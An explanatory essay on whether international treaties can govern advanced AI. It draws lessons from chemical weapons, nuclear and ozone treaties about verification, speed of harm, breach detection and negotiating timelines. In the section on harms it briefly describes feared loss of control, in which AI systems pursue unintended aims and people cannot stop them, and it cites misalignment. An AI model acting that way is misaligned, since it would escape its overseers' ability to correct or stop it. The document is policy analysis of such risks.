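# Can international treaties govern fast-moving, hard-to-observe hazards such as advanced AI?

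## How treaties control dangerous technologies

A treaty is, roughly, a written agreement between states under international law, whatever the document is called (*Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, 1969). Governments have used treaties to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, abolish chemical weapons and phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Some people now want treaties for advanced AI too. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found a growing number of proposals for international agreements since 2023. The heads of two leading AI companies, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, have suggested modelling a world AI body on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the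 security scholars Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn respond to Hassabis and Altman, arguing that the comparison is misleading.

### The parts of a hazard treaty

A complete hazard treaty has five parts: a limit, declarations of what each party holds, verification, a procedure for changing the rules, and consequences for a breach. The *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993) explicitly includes all five.

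The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts toxic chemicals according to their purpose. It defines a "toxic chemical" as any chemical that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. This definition covers many ordinary industrial chemicals, such as chlorine, a well-known commercial product that was also used as a weapon in the First World War. Such materials are dual-use, meaning that they serve both permitted and forbidden purposes. The Convention therefore bans chemical weapons outright but leaves each party the right to make and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes, and it lists the substances that need monitoring in three Schedules. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* instead sets different rules for different states. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 promise not to pass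 nuclear weapons on, all other parties promise not to acquire them, and all parties keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy.

The next step is for states to declare what they have. Within 30 days of the Chemical Weapons Convention taking effect for it, a state must declare its chemical weapons, the plants that made them and its relevant civilian facilities, and it must update the civilian part every year. Inspectors can then check sites against the declaration instead of having to search the whole country.

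Monitoring means collecting data on what the parties to a treaty are doing, and verification means using that data to judge whether they are keeping the agreement. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the effort varies with the danger. Weapons stores and Schedule 1 chemicals get systematic on-site inspection and permanent instruments, while for Schedules 2 and 3 inspectors rely on data reports as well as visits. A party that suspects another of using an undeclared site can demand a challenge inspection. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of five security agreements, describes these inspections as starting within 12 hours of notification, with no right of refusal. The Biological Weapons Convention, also in the comparison, has no formal inspection process, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme while a party to it until defectors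 exposed the work.

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention provides a slow procedure and a faster one for changing the treaty's rules. An amendment needs a special conference, a majority of all parties with no votes against, and then ratification by every state that voted in favour. Technical changes to the annexes, including the lists of chemicals, can use the faster procedure. The Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, has 90 days to make a recommendation, and the parties then have 90 days to object. If none does, the change takes effect 180 days after the official notice of approval. The process takes about a year if the Council and the parties use all the time allowed. A single objection sends the question to the next full conference.

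Under Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the conference of the parties can respond to a breach by suspending the violator's rights and privileges, recommending collective measures to the other members and, in grave cases, taking the matter to the United Nations General Assembly and Security Council. According to The Trench, a blog on chemical and biological disarmament, the parties first used the article in April 2021, against Syria, 24 years after the treaty took effect. Similarly, the IAEA's board can report a state to the Security Council, but only the Council can impose sanctions or authorise force.

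### From negotiation to entry into force

None of these parts is binding when negotiations end. Delegations first negotiate a text and adopt it, which fixes the wording. For the Chemical Weapons Convention, this took 12 years according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, and 20 according to the ICRC's *Chemical Weapons Convention enters into force*, which dates the talks from 1972. Delegations adopted the text in September 1992, and it opened for signature in January 1993.

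When a treaty requires ratification, signing it does not yet bind a state, but it does oblige the state to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, as the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains. A state consents to be bound by ratifying. The time between signing and ratifying lets a government win approval at home (in the United States, from two-thirds of the Senate) and pass the laws it will need. A state that missed the signing can usually join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

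Even after a state ratifies a treaty, the treaty may not take effect until enough other states have ratified it. The Chemical Weapons Convention required 65 ratifications, followed by a wait of 180 days. Hungary supplied the 65th on 31 October 1996, and the Convention entered into force on 29 April 1997, more than four years after it opened for signature. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required ratification by forty states plus the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom, three of the main holders of nuclear weapons. The choice of rule matters for any technology that a few states dominate, because a treaty that requires only a certain number of ratifications can in principle take effect without those states.

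A treaty does not bind a state that stays out. The NTI, a non-profit group that tracks weapons of mass destruction, lists 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, one state that has signed without ratifying and three that have never signed. A party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can also withdraw by giving three months' notice and stating its reasons, if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk.

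### Two kinds of verification

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026), who both come from nuclear policy, complain that people who borrow from nuclear history for AI often confuse two different jobs.

One job of verification is to check that a state's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian. The IAEA does this through safeguards, which combine accounting, inspection and surveillance and should reveal in good time if anyone diverts a significant quantity of nuclear material that could be used in weapons. Panda and McKeon call this intra-state verification. The state has promised to have no nuclear weapons, and an international agency inspects its power plants and fuel factories for signs that it is breaking that promise.

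The other job of verification is to check whether rival states comply with arms limits. In this inter-state verification, each side usually has the weapons legally and wants to know that the other is not exceeding the agreed number or testing new ones. The methods vary. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles relied on very intrusive inspection, while the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban works entirely at a distance. States also use national technical means, which are their own tools for watching from outside, such as satellites and seismic sensors.

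In either case, how much checking is enough is a political judgment. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) gives an example from early 1963, when the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban and Nikita Khrushchev offered three. Inspections were needed because seismology could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each one was also a chance to spy. Neither number came from a technical expert. The negotiators never agreed on one, and that year's treaty did not ban underground tests. Panda and McKeon also argue that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, despite real limits in the equipment.

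Writers on AI treaties usually envision inspections like the IAEA's, which would check what a country's data centers are computing. Yet an agreement between the United States and China would be closer to arms control, a bargain between rivals who both keep the technology. Daley's test case combines such a bargain with inspection tools that resemble IAEA safeguards. Each government would have to declare any very large AI training run in advance, and a jointly run secretariat would compare records of chip use with inventories of chips.

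### What an AI treaty would have to govern

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. It is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The weights start out random. During training, software feeds the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words, on many thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months. Developers then usually set the model tasks, such as writing a program that must pass certain tests, and adjust the weights to favour the attempts that succeed.

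The whole computation is a training run. Compute means the computing work, counted in arithmetic operations, and also the chips that do it. A common rule of thumb for the main phase of training is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights in use and $D$ the number of words or word fragments in the training data. A model with 500 billion weights that learns from 20 trillion fragments needs about $6 \times 10^{25}$ operations. Many proposals for AI rules rest on a compute threshold, an amount above which a rule applies, because developers can estimate the figure before they start and because computing on that scale needs large buildings and a great deal of electricity.

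Inference means running the model after training. Each fragment of output takes only about $2N$ operations, far fewer than the training run, but a company that serves millions of users repeats the process constantly. Inference is now also part of training, since a model that learns from its own attempts has to produce them first. Training produces a file of weights. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model, and copying the file costs almost nothing. The chips are harder to obtain. Horowitz and Kahn note that TSMC in Taiwan dominates the manufacture of the most advanced ones, ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines TSMC depends on, and the American company NVIDIA dominates design.

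The harms people fear from AI fall roughly under misuse, accidents and loss of human control. Misuse means that someone uses a model to carry out attacks or develop weapons. In September 2026, two weeks before a planned summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, Hendrix (2026), in *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*, opened a panel by reading out recent headlines, including reports that Iran had used an American model to target US warships and that Yemen's Houthis had tried to build ballistic missiles with AI help. Accidents happen without bad intent, when a system malfunctions or its users rely on it where it fails. Loss of control is the fear that capable systems will pursue aims their makers did not intend and that people will be unable to stop them. Hendrix also read headlines about a "rogue" hack involving OpenAI and about AI researchers warning of human extinction.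 Wasil and colleagues recount that at a British summit in 2023, more than 20 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged in general terms the risks from deliberate misuse and from unintended misalignment, the mismatch between what a system does and what its makers meant it to do.

### The argument against AI treaties

Critics make the case against AI treaties in many versions. Most of them draw on these four premises, which together lead to a conclusion.

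1. The technology changes faster than treaty rules can.
2. Outsiders can observe neither the danger nor a breach well enough.
3. States will not limit what they regard as a source of power.
4. Nobody can answer a breach before it has paid off.

Therefore treaties of the known kind cannot govern AI.

Fully proving any one of the four premises would establish most of the conclusion. Defending treaties requires finding one treaty to which none of the premises applies. Daley warns that the remedies can conflict, because closer inspection gives more assurance but also exposes more secrets.

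Even supporters of international law tend to complain that it moves too slowly for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, lists AI's fast and uncertain development among the standard objections to nuclear models. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, says governance frameworks "lag dangerously behind", but it proposes a dedicated AI institution as the remedy, citing the IAEA as a precedent. An opinion piece in Singapore Law Watch concedes that UN processes are slow but defends them because every country has a seat. Wasil and colleagues treat pace as a design problem and recommend governing bodies with enough technical expertise to adapt quickly.

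Sources disagree more sharply about whether compliance can be observed. Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no input as controllable as enriched uranium or plutonium. They say chips come closest, but smugglers have already moved large numbers of advanced chips to China, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. *Treaty-Following AI*, from the Institute for Law & AI, raises a separate concern about how intrusive the monitoring of states' AI agents would have to be. By contrast, Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that states can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Daley says that data centers and their power supplies are visible and that their operators could be made to hand over logs, but he doubts that nervous governments would accept the remaining uncertainty.

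History suggests that arms control depends on the balance of power between rivals. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a study included in Hatz's review, attribute the rejection to Soviet suspicion that the plan would cement American dominance. They argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. In *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, Mahmood (2026) similarly argues that arms control has worked only between equals, and says that Washington wants a two-year lead before it talks to Beijing. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that trust is unnecessary, and that shared warning signs and enforceable brakes would be enough if each side were sufficiently confident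 that the other was also constrained.

The critics themselves disagree about timing. Daley asks whether cheating would be detected soon enough for the information to be useful, and allows that a large enough lead in AI might prove durable and decisive, so that late detection would be useless. Horowitz and Kahn, who reject the nuclear model, give a reason to doubt that a lead would be decisive. They point out that the value of AI rises by degrees, whereas a country either has the bomb or does not. If so, a country that cheats gains less at once, and the other parties have longer to react. They make an exception for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, which might give its creator a lasting advantage, but they consider the idea unproven.

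*Defeatism on AI regulation is counter productive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a widespread belief that AI treaties are impossible and rejects it. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, call for urgent international legal work, and some campaigners have already drafted a treaty, published as *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that states should govern AI at home before they aim for international frameworks. Horowitz and Kahn also still see a role for international rules. They look to the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards for air travel, and to an existing treaty, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

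## What makes a hazard fast or hard to see

Treaties already cover several hazards that were fast or hard to see, and damage to the ozone layer is the best-documented example. These hazards test the first two premises of the case against AI treaties, that the technology changes too fast and is too hard to observe. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, describes military AI as hard to see, highly dual-use and developing too quickly for diplomats to keep up. However, "fast" and "visible" each have several meanings, and a hazard can be fast in one sense and slow in another.

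### Three kinds of speed, four kinds of visibility

One kind of speed is the pace of the technology, or how quickly people find new or cheaper ways to make the dangerous thing. A treaty that lists particular substances or sets a numerical limit becomes outdated at this pace. Another is the speed of harm, the time between someone breaking the rules and people getting hurt. A third is breakout time, the time between a state's decision to break the rules and its possession of what they forbid. These speeds can differ widely for the same hazard. The best-known nerve agents, for example, are many decades old but kill within minutes.

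A hazard's harm is visible if people can tell that damage is happening and what is causing it. The activity behind it is visible if outsiders can tell that a factory, laboratory or data center is at work. Distinguishability is how easily they can tell forbidden work from permitted work once they have found it. A breach is visible if the other parties learn that someone has broken the rules, and preferably who. Timing also matters. Daley points out that a system that detects a forbidden training run only after someone has trained and copied the model can inform the other parties but can't warn them in advance.

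### Ozone: a treaty before the proof

The ozone layer is a thin scattering of gas high in the atmosphere that absorbs harmful ultraviolet light. From the 1930s onward, manufacturers put synthetic gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. CFCs passed all the usual safety tests. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs survive in the lower air, drift upward for years and then break apart under radiation, releasing chlorine that destroys ozone.

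When the Montreal Protocol was negotiated, nobody could see or feel the ozone loss it was meant to prevent. Benedick (2005), who had been the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes. Ultraviolet light at ground level had, if anything, decreased. The computer models gave different answers each time scientists refined them, and they predicted no global loss for at least twenty years at existing levels of emissions.

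The first clear sign of ozone loss came from the British station at Halley in Antarctica, which had measured ozone since 1956 with an instrument that records ultraviolet light reaching the ground. In *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, published by UKRI, Britain's public research funder, the physicist Jonathan Shanklin recalls working through a backlog of paper readings in the hope of reassuring the public that nothing had changed. Instead he found that spring ozone had been falling since the late 1970s. By 1984 the layer over Halley was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985) reported the loss in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* and noted that standard models, built for a latitude of 30° north, had suggested only small changes for at least another decade.

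American and Japanese satellites had passed over the Antarctic ozone hole, but according to Benedick, their software automatically rejected readings so far below what the models predicted. He also writes that chlorine over Antarctica had risen from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about three times that with no visible effect on ozone. The spring ozone collapsed once chlorine passed two parts per billion, a threshold that no one had foreseen.

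Formal talks on controls began in December 1986, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol nine months later, in September 1987 (National Security Archive, *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero*, 2024). It took effect on 1 January 1989. Its original terms were modest, freezing CFCs at 1986 levels from 1990 and halving them by 1999.

When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, scientists still had competing explanations for the Antarctic ozone hole, including upwelling air and solar activity. The decisive measurements came from a research aircraft that flew south from Chile into the hole on 16 September 1987, the day of the signing. According to NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, the aircraft's instruments recorded a form of chlorine rising sharply where ozone fell. Two weeks later, in the Los Angeles Times' *Antarctica's Ozone Shield Shrinks to Thinnest Ever*, the expedition's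 scientists were still calling their picture "provisional". In March 1988, an international panel confirmed that ozone had also declined over populated regions. That July, Physics Today's *Ozone Depletion at the Poles* (1988) reported that the full Antarctic data left no doubt about the human cause.

Accounts differ on how much the hole influenced the negotiators. Benedick says most scientists treated it as an anomaly during the talks. UKRI says the discovery led directly to the treaty, and cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that the Protocol would otherwise have come five to ten years later. In a separate history of the expedition, NOAA says the expedition's results immediately affected the Montreal meeting. All three could be largely right if the hole frightened governments before anyone had proved its cause. In *How the Montreal Protocol helped save the climate* (Chemnick, 2022),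 David Fahey, a NOAA scientist on the expedition, says governments signed without being sure what had caused the hole.

The ozone case therefore counts against the idea that treaties need visible harm and settled science. It is weaker evidence that treaties can keep up with fast-moving hazards, because the chemicals had barely changed in fifty years and the damage built up slowly enough for governments to start with a modest cut and tighten it as evidence came in.

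### The forbidden CFC-11

Governments later turned the cuts into a ban on nearly all production by 2010. From 2006 they reported almost no production of CFC-11, which is found mostly in insulating foam. Old foam would keep leaking the gas, but less each year, so the amount in the air should have fallen faster and faster.

*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) analysed air from remote stations around the world. The concentration of CFC-11 fell by a steady 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017.

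A slower decline in CFC-11 could mean new emissions, or that winds were carrying the gas differently and less of it was breaking down. Two other observations pointed to emissions. Most CFC-11 comes from the Northern Hemisphere and takes time to mix across the equator, so extra emissions widen the difference in concentration between north and south, and that difference grew by 50 per cent. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, autumn air that was rich in CFC-11 also became rich in other industrial gases after 2012, including some that eastern Asia emits in large amounts.

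Montzka and colleagues used a simple model of the atmosphere to estimate that emissions had risen from 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes, plus or minus 5,000. More detailed simulations suggested that shifting air currents might account for up to half of the apparent increase. Old foam was an unlikely source because it would have had to start leaking about twice as fast, leaving unreported new production as the remaining explanation.

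Hawaii is too far from Asia for measurements there to pin down a source. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used measurements from much closer stations, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. They used weather data to simulate the paths of pollution plumes and compared the results with the measured concentrations, as they explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The increase from eastern China explained at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise, and by 2021 nobody had located the rest.

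Air samples also could not show which industry was responsible, so investigators had to find out on the ground. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* mentions earlier reports by the New York Times and a campaign group, the Environmental Investigation Agency, that Chinese foam makers were using the banned gas. Chinese authorities had by then closed some illegal plants.

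Global annual emissions of CFC-11 fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly 52,000, close to their level before the breach. Emissions from eastern China averaged 7,200 tonnes in 2008–2012, rose considerably, and then fell to about 5,000. Exposure and enforcement probably explain much of the decline. But emissions of two related chemicals in the region began to drop one to two years before those of CFC-11, so illegal production may have started shrinking before the first paper came out in May 2018. Chinese inspectors also found far less illegal production than the measurements implied.

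Scientists published evidence of a breach about five years after the extra CFC-11 emissions began in 2013, and took another year to trace much of the increase to one region. The parties' own production reports had shown nothing wrong. The delay was tolerable because CFC-11 does its damage over decades. Even so, the illegal production probably left between 90,000 and 725,000 extra tonnes of CFC-11 in foam, which will keep leaking. If a hazard did most of its damage within weeks, the same monitoring would reveal the breach only after that damage was done.

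Seeing the ozone layer recover also takes a long time, because only long, unbroken records can separate the trend from year-to-year swings. WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, ranks the 2025 ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. Then in November NOAA (2026) reported a greater loss this year, but attributed it to the weather and said the long-term recovery was still on track. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) relays a WMO warning that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing.

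### Cooperation when nobody knows where the line is

The ozone negotiators did not know that chlorine had a threshold. Some fears about AI similarly involve an unknown threshold. A disaster might become likely beyond some level of capability, but no one can say what that level is. Does this kind of uncertainty stop people from cooperating?

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this with 500 students in Germany, in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. For every chip bought, each member of the group received €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Players first announced a group target and a personal pledge, both non-binding, and then bought their chips without seeing what the others were buying.

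In one version of the game everyone knew that the threshold was 150 chips. In the other four, a computer drew it at random after play, from a range centred on 150. Theory predicts that cooperation should fail once the range is wider than

$$\phi = \frac{X}{c_B - b} = \frac{15}{1 - 0.05} \approx 15.8 \text{ chips}$$

where $X$ is the loss, $c_B$ the price of an expensive chip and $b$ what that chip pays back to its buyer. Suppose that a group is about to buy just enough chips to be safe wherever the threshold falls. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €0.95. If the range is 10 chips wide, this adds a one-in-ten chance of losing €15, an expected cost of €1.50, and buying the chip is worthwhile. If the range is 20 chips wide, the expected cost is only €0.75, and a selfish player holds back. So does everyone else.

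The students behaved much as the formula predicts.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

With a threshold range of 145 to 155, the six groups that did not do enough to be certain of avoiding the loss still had at least a 30 per cent chance of doing so. With the widest range, only one group had any chance of avoiding it, and that chance was 7 per cent. Uncertainty about the size of the loss seems to matter much less than uncertainty about the threshold. In Barrett and Dannenberg's *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), groups cooperated to avoid a known threshold even when they did not know how much they would lose by crossing it.

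Real negotiators meet repeatedly and learn as they go, so Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had groups of six play for ten rounds. The threshold was either known to be $120 or random between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups with a random threshold received a warning that narrowed the range. When the threshold was known, 90 per cent of groups contributed at least $120, compared with 30 per cent when it was unknown and there was no warning. A vague warning ($84 to $156) raised the share to only 40 per cent, and a precise one ($108 to $132) raised it to 70 per cent. Each condition had ten groups, so the gap between 30 and 70 per cent could be chance, but the precise warning clearly raised contributions in the later rounds.

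The results apply only partly to states. The incentive to hold back comes from arithmetic, so it applies to governments as much as to students. But the players were equals, knew the odds exactly and could not punish anyone. States can punish each other, and the Montreal Protocol succeeded even though its negotiators were unaware of the threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg credit its trade restrictions, which gave countries a reason to comply that did not depend on fear of a tipping point.

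Cooperation on AI looks harder than in the experimental game, for two reasons. Nobody can locate a threshold for an AI catastrophe to within 10 per cent, and many people doubt that one exists. Also, only the group's total mattered in the game, whereas a single AI developer might cross a dangerous line even if all the others showed restraint. If the experiments are any guide, a shared fear of catastrophe will not hold an AI agreement together unless the parties add penalties or rewards.

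### Six hazards compared

On the three kinds of speed and four kinds of visibility, frontier AI and five older hazards compare roughly as follows.

| | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Nuclear tests | Uranium enrichment | Nerve agents | Pathogens | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of the technology | Slow: CFCs date from the 1930s | Slow: an explosion still shakes the ground | Slow: centrifuges improve over decades | Slow: the main agents are decades old | Fast: gene editing and synthesis keep getting cheaper | Very fast: new methods get more from the same compute |
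| Speed of harm | Slow: the gases act over decades | Mixed: fallout spreads in days, but new weapons take years | Delayed: someone must first build and use a bomb | Very fast: victims can die in minutes | Medium: infections take days or weeks to spread | Unknown: an attack could take hours, and loss of control has no precedent |
| Breakout time | Probably months: makers of related chemicals have similar equipment | Months or more: crews must prepare a site | Weeks to years: it depends on centrifuges and stocks | Weeks to months for a state with a chemical industry | Possibly weeks: a small sample can grow into a large one | Weeks or months to train a model, far less to copy one |
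| Visibility of the harm | Low: only instruments revealed it | Mixed: the blast is obvious, the fallout is not | None before use: stored uranium injures nobody | High: symptoms are sudden and distinctive | Mixed: an attack can look like a natural outbreak | Mixed: victims may notice an attack but not AI's part in it |
| Visibility of the activity | High in the air, low at the factory | High: seismic sensors work at long range | Low: a plant can fit underground | Low: a small plant is enough | Very low: a laboratory is enough | High for large training runs, which need much power; low for running a copied model |
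| Distinguishability | Fairly high: few permitted uses remain | Fairly high: only some tests resemble earthquakes | Low: the same machines make reactor fuel | Mixed: the agents have few peaceful uses, their ingredients many | Low: a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons | Low: one cluster can serve business, science and the military |
| Visibility of a breach | High but late: CFC-11 took five years | High for large tests, lower for those in a muffling cavity | High at declared plants, low at secret ones | Low until someone uses the weapon | Very low: the Soviet programme stayed secret until defectors spoke | Untested: chip records might expose a large run but miss scattered ones |

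Most of the older hazards were also hard to see in at least one important way. Large training runs are at least as easy to detect as work on nerve agents or pathogens, but finding the data center doesn't show what it is used for. Daley notes that the same machines may be used for permitted research, commercial products or intelligence work. Enrichment plants and biological laboratories present the same difficulty. The ozone rules have a similar problem, because the Montreal Protocol allows companies to make some of the chemicals it controls as raw material for other products. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that rising emissions from this feedstock, together with space debris, could set back the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

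AI stands out more clearly for how fast it changes, which also makes it harder to observe. Seismologists could use the same methods to recognise underground explosions for decades, but a compute threshold goes out of date sooner. As Daley explains, better algorithms may let a developer build the kind of model the threshold was meant to prevent while staying under it, and letting a finished model compute for longer can add new abilities without another training run. Inspectors could then monitor training perfectly and still learn little about the danger.

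AI is also unusually easy to copy, though pathogens share this trait, since a stolen sample can multiply. Pathogens resemble AI more than any other hazard in the table, so the record of the Biological Weapons Convention should worry supporters of an AI treaty. The convention's lack of inspections is not unusual. Nearly 40 per cent of the 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 that Wan and colleagues examined had no oversight of any kind.

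## How quickly treaties can be made and revised

The first premise in the case against AI treaties is that AI changes faster than treaty rules can. Testing this premise requires comparing how long governments take to make and revise treaties with how long a rule about AI stays useful.

### From first talks to binding rules

| Treaty | Formal talks | From signature to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
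| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Ten days, after nearly five years of talks on a wider ban | Two months |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | About three years from the first full draft | 20 months |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) | A few months | 16 years |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Nine months | 15 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 12 or 20 years, depending on the starting date | Four years and three months |
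| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (1996) | Two years and eight months | Not in force after 30 years |

The fastest of these was the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and initialled a text on 25 July, and the treaty took effect on 10 October. They could move so fast because they left out underground tests, the one kind that seemed to need inspections on foreign soil. Each side could watch for the other kinds with its own monitoring equipment. A similarly quick AI treaty would probably cover only what governments can already observe without inspections in other countries.

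A treaty can take far longer to enter into force than to negotiate. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and several of them, including the United States and China, never have. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground tests to 150 kilotons, took 16 years to enter into force, although both superpowers said in 1976 that they would respect the limit in the meantime. Governments can follow a treaty before it binds them, but until it does, the other side has no legal right to check their compliance.

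In 2023 Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, estimated how long the United States and China would need to agree on rules for large AI training runs. His answer was about four years, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lies between two and eight. He began with the average negotiating times of five groups of past agreements and weighted each group by how relevant he thought it was:

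$$0.1(3.4) + 0.2(3.9) + 0.2(9.4) + 0.2(2.9) + 0.3(3.2) \approx 4.5 \text{ years}$$

In order, the groups are nuclear arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow, the first agreements to cover each main category of nuclear weapon, richer countries' safeguards agreements with the IAEA, all multilateral agreements since 1945, and the subset of these that concerned security and came from a great power. Guest then shortened the result slightly, mainly because he expected frightened governments to hurry.

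The safeguards agreements raise the average considerably; without them, and with the other weights scaled up, it would be about 3.3 years. They also fit the question least well, since they are timed from the day a country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the day its safeguards agreement took effect. On the other hand, Guest's figures leave out most of the informal diplomacy that comes before formal talks.

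Guest's four-year forecast starts only once fear of AI has become widespread among leaders and the public in both countries. Even then, and even if campaigners pushed hard, he gave serious negotiations only a 40 per cent chance. He thought it 70 per cent likely that, within six months of signing, the parties would be applying the agreement or at least mostly following it. He did not estimate how much time the world would have before a catastrophe, so his forecast alone cannot show that four years is too slow. The forecast is also more than three years old. The Council of Europe's convention on AI took about two years to negotiate, which suggests that talks on AI need not be unusually slow, though the convention requires much less of governments than a limit on training runs would.

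### Technical work before the talks

Negotiators spend part of their time working out whether compliance with the rules they are discussing could be verified, and governments can do that work before they agree on anything else. In 1976, when a comprehensive test ban was still a distant prospect, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, a group of seismologists from Western, Soviet-bloc and non-aligned countries. Their job was to design a worldwide exchange of earthquake data that could also reveal underground explosions.

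The experts tested their system three times. In 1984, seismic stations sent basic readings over the network that weather services use. In 1991, the stations sent fuller recordings to experimental data centers. The third test began in January 1995 and ran continuously. Negotiations on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty had opened a year earlier, so delegates could look at a working prototype while they argued about what the treaty should require. Much of the prototype's design went into the treaty's monitoring system.

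The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 helped to revive a stalled treaty. American officials suspected from seismic readings that some Soviet tests had exceeded the treaty's 150-kiloton limit. But explosions of the same size produce stronger or weaker signals in different rock, and the rock at the Soviet site differed from the rock in Nevada. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. Besides seismic instruments, the Americans used a cable buried close to the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens reveals the size of the explosion.

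The two governments signed new verification rules in June 1990, the US Senate approved the treaty 98 to 0 that September, and it took effect in December. The experiment was probably not the main reason for the agreement, since Mikhail Gorbachev had already changed Soviet policy on inspection generally. But it gave both sides a method they had tried on each other's territory, so negotiators did not have to argue about its accuracy in the abstract.

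Guest draws a similar lesson for AI. Of the preparations he considered, he was most enthusiastic about developing and testing ways to monitor chip use, which he thought an agreement on training runs would need. The test-ban record supports him, but the seismologists had been working for almost 18 years when the negotiations opened, and the treaty they prepared for is still not in force.

### Changing the rules without ratifying them again

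Under international law, a treaty amendment by default binds only the states that accept it. Negotiators can write a quicker process into the treaty, but many do not. Of 691 environmental agreements signed between three or more states from 1857 to 2015, only 335 contain an amendment procedure. Agreements with a procedure have been amended 1.42 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for those without one. Some of that gap must exist because governments that expect to revise a treaty are more likely to include a procedure for doing so.

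An amendment procedure does not always make a treaty easier to change. The 335 agreements contain 491 procedures, and about 54 per cent of these let any one party block an amendment. Another 39 per cent let a majority adopt an amendment but allow the other parties to decline it. Agreements with this kind of procedure have been amended most often, 2.75 times on average. In the remaining 6 per cent, a majority can bind the minority or make it leave the treaty.

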